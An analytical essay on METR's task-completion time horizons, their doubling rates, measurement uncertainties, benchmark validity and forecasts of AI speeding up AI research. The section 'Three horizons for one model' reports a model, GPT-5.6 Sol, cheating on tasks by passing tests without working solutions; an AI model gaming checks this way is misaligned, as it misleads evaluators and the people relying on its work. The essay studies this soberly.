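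METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An agent then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

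P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β is 1. Its chance of success on a 30-minute task is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. On an eight-hour task, the chance is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Real curves can be flatter than this. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), puts its 80% horizon at about four hours.

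A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help mostly with the mixed third.

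In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't test reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these models. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, requiring higher reliability mainly delays when agents can do tasks of a given length. For the agent above, the 99% horizon is 120/99 minutes, or about 73 seconds, and it would have to double 6.6 times to reach two hours. But METR can't measure a 99% horizon directly without many more tasks, most of them very short.

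### How fast the horizon is growing

The growth rate depends heavily on which years are included. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives three doubling times. The last column of the table uses each to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, to a working month of 167 hours.

| Start of the fitted period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a month |
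|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For the update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

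Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. When an agent solves most of the hardest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its ability ends. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

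The human times are uncertain too. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up, METR records two hours, although the task would probably take a typical person longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

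An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an agent either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly got harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could make growth look too fast while models were crossing that range. METR put GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about five minutes, so this may explain part of the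 rapid growth since 2024. It can't explain growth beyond 30 minutes, where the relationship between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line again.

### Three horizons for one model

Cheating adds an even larger uncertainty. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon, which differ in how it scored runs where the model had cheated. The estimate is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The third estimate, 71 hours, presumably leaves them out. METR didn't consider the results robust.

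The highest estimate of Sol's horizon is at least 24 times the lowest. That difference is about 4.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. The lowest estimate puts Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, which came out in February and has a 12-hour horizon, while the highest puts it above a working month.

Counting cheating as failure seems better for predicting useful work, since an employer has no use for a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

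Forecasters also estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't measured. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the horizon roughly doubles with every five-point gain on its Capabilities Index. In an earlier essay, Naam used this rule to calculate 80% horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Such estimates share the problems of METR's tasks and also depend on the old relationship between index scores and horizons still holding.

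### Whether the trend will continue

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the measurements include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

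This supports extrapolation. METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line. It sees no reason yet to fit an S-shaped curve, because the data don't show growth levelling off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so a good fit to past data can't show when growth will slow.

A better reason to expect slowing would be that something driving recent growth is running out. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) suggests that this is happening with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If a company raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 50%, the share grows fiftyfold but can then only double once more. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore predicts a return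 to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, though it still gives a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Researchers also disagree about what is driving the recent progress at Anthropic. METR attributed most of the acceleration there to the company's use of AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't settle how much came from AI. If they are right, progress could slow once spending growth slows. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion.

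### Whether the tasks represent research work

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would cover only METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reviews METR's own list of differences between these tasks and real work. A program scores every task, no task involves dealing with anyone else, and few require careful use of a scarce resource or punish a single mistake. He adds that the people who provided the human times were a small and biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark indicates almost nothing about whether AI will replace much human work.

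That conclusion seems too strong, because debugging and running experiments are part of research even when a program can score the result. In 2024, David Owen interviewed eight AI researchers about automating their work for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Planning and forming hypotheses were vital but seemed to take little of their time, while coding and debugging took much more, even for senior researchers. Owen showed them example benchmark tasks, such as putting a more efficient attention mechanism into an existing language model and testing it. Six of the eight expected that agents able to do such tasks alone would automate a substantial part of their work.

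They disagreed widely about the size of that part. One researcher said it would be 60% of their time. Another thought the same task would save hours or days in a project of several months. If it saved three days out of 60, the project would finish 5% sooner. Two participants doubted that the tests had much value, because their own work was more open-ended.

AI benchmarks are often only weakly linked to the ability they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found problems in how researchers defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. The review is a reason to ask for evidence that an agent benchmark is valid, but it doesn't show that any particular one is invalid, since most of the benchmarks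 it covered had nothing to do with research agents.

More direct evidence comes from people who would have to use an agent's work. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to add to the project without changes. Common faults included missing documentation and inadequate tests.

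Later results were better, but they can't be read as a trend because they come from different projects with different standards. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, for poor code quality or for breaking a project's conventions. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough to merge. The speedrun has an unusually clear goal, and its maintainer may care less about tidy code than the maintainers of a widely used library do.

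A stricter standard can have a large effect on a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work from the agent with a two-hour horizon, at every task length, its success rate would always be below 50% and it would have no 50% horizon. That would exaggerate the problem, since some rejected work might need only ten minutes of tidying. METR acknowledges that pass-or-fail scoring loses this kind of information.

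### Whether skill at verifiable tasks carries over

Progress is likely to be uneven because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check many attempts quickly, as it can in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, since it may take a year to learn whether the choice was right.

METR's November measurements are consistent with this. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the shadow evaluations, told reporters that he wasn't surprised but that researchers need to do much more work of this kind. The evaluation-design result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many human-designed evaluations the same researchers would consider useful, because most people's first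 ideas for an evaluation are probably not very good either.

METR had already begun to consider measures other than time horizons. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. One was a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and in another the model had to judge conceptual arguments.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its staff, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index. A high score on the index is therefore not enough to predict acceptable work at one research organisation. But scores could still correlate with the quality of work, since models with higher scores may come closer to the standard.

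Naam compares the horizons implied by benchmark scores with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a horizon of about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for impossible or ambiguous requests. Benchmark scores implied horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Some of this gap comes from the definition of human time. METR's participants are new to each task, whereas a company's researchers know their own code. Naam says METR estimated this effect at up to tenfold. A tenfold correction would reduce OpenAI's 33-fold gap to about threefold, though the true correction could be smaller.

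People who trust the extrapolation can reply that even a large gap is only a delay. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. Naam concedes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take 20 months at the fastest rate in METR's January table and under four years at the slowest, but he argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied.

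OpenAI's results for longer tasks suggest the opposite. Between March and October, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, which raised the odds of success from 0.30 to 0.85. On the simple curve with β = 1, the horizon grows in proportion to the odds, so it grew 2.9-fold in seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. This is close to many estimates for METR's tasks. Both results could be correct if agents have improved more on long tasks than at avoiding occasional failures on short ones. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so both growth rates are uncertain.

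All of these are tasks that somebody has already defined. Evidence from tasks closer to open-ended research is thinner and more mixed. Models in TasteVal quickly overtook experts at directing experiments towards a known metric, while agents in InnovationEval recovered at most about 35% of an advance made by people. Both shadow papers by Opus 4.8 failed. We would expect early failures like these whether open-ended ability is growing exponentially from a low level or hardly growing, and only repeated tests of newer models can show which is happening.

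### Amdahl's law and the untested parts

Suppose that agents really do become excellent at everything the benchmarks cover. The effect on research then depends on what remains. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall speed-up when a share p of the work becomes s times as fast:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If 80% of the work becomes 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Making that 80% infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only to 5, because the other 20% still takes as long as before.

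Kapoor and Narayanan use this argument in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Judgement may be one bottleneck, but they also mention compute, data from real-world experiments, and bottlenecks nobody has noticed because they aren't slowing progress yet. They point out that few people saw the importance of good training environments for reinforcement learning until companies needed them.

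The remaining share needn't stay at 20%. If agents learn to do half of it as fast as the work they already do, the speed-up rises to 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. If they leave only 5%, it rises to about 17. Automating the last few per cent raises the speed-up far more than automating the first few, so a forecaster who expects agents to take over nearly everything can expect a sudden acceleration near the end.

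Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of each kind of work, but researchers can also change how they work. With faster engineering, a team might test ten ideas instead of spending a week debating which two to try. Experiments would then replace some of the judgement, but only if the team has enough computers to run them and somebody who can interpret the results.

OpenAI's figures show that a large increase in code output can come with a much smaller increase in experiments. Naam notes that the company's researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person as its 2025 average and that its engineers shipped about 7 times as much code. The number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That number doesn't measure progress, because better experiments could make research more than 1.6 times as productive. But something other than writing code must have limited the number of experiments,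 probably a shortage of compute.

Anthropic made a similar point about Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff reported being about four times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI, but the company estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic did nearly double, mostly because of AI. Either the models improved enormously within months, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

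Time shares also leave out how well each task is done. According to Owen's interviews, choosing a hypothesis takes little of a project's time, so Amdahl's law would give it little weight. But if an agent picks a worthless hypothesis, finishing the project in a day instead of three months produces no useful research.

However, people can supply the judgement that agents lack. METR notes that a person working with an agent may outperform either alone, and that its expenditure horizon does not measure this. AI could therefore speed up research considerably while remaining poor at open-ended work. Predicting fully automated research is a stronger claim, because people would no longer make the choices that agents make badly.

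### What forecasters conclude

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. According to Naam, the scenario implied an 80% horizon of about 11 hours by July 2026. He compares this with roughly 15 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks, though the project was forecasting horizons on METR's scale and knew that real work might differ. The project's staff still expect roughly the future that the scenario describes.

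Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress wherever a program can check success, for example in making AI systems cheaper to run, but they don't expect this to produce explosive progress in every area. Their collaborators on the shadow evaluations disagreed about why the agents failed. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, and others thought the agents got stuck on early conclusions and couldn't use criticism. A better harness might fix the second problem more easily than a lack of creativity.

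Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each improvement would have to lead to another at least as large, but now leads to one only 10–20% as large. Together, all the later improvements then add only 11–25% to the first. He published this estimate before METR reported its findings at Anthropic, and says he could be wrong.

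METR's own work doesn't clearly support either side. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic came mostly from people working with AI, and it concluded from its NanoGPT experiment that agents working alone weren't having a dramatic effect on that problem.

Some of the disagreement is about the term "recursive self-improvement", which can mean anything from a researcher using a coding assistant to a runaway rise to superintelligence. Tom Cunningham has written a guide to its many meanings, and Naam distinguishes five types. Two people who agree about what AI can do today may therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun or is far away.

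### The record of forecasts that were too low

Forecasts of agent progress have a poor record, which is a problem for sceptics. *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* (2026) reports that Cotra, a researcher at METR, revised her predictions for software agents after only a month because she had underestimated them. The best time horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 in ten weeks. However, the 12-hour estimate has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so some of her apparent error may have been noise.

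Researchers have also forecast the time horizon for tasks that models do without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the horizon for Astra, released in September 2026, is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks.

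In 2024, six of Owen's eight researchers doubted that agents would soon be able to do his example tasks alone. In the shadow evaluations two years later, agents did all the research engineering themselves.

These forecasters underestimated how quickly agents would improve at tasks with checkable answers. Their mistakes are a good reason to expect further high scores and a reason to distrust confident claims that a benchmark will stay difficult for years. They are much weaker evidence of how well a score predicts research ability, because none of the forecasts tested that link. For example, someone could predict every METR horizon correctly and still be wrong about when an agent will write a publishable paper.

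According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate was much higher, at 1.9. Underestimating the pace of AI development matters more than misjudging one benchmark, although METR's estimate also rests on tasks that are easy to verify.

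Before the shadow evaluations, most of the coauthors underestimated how well the agents would handle the engineering, but most also expected poor creativity and judgement to be the likely cause of failure. They were largely right about the cause of failure on the two papers tested.
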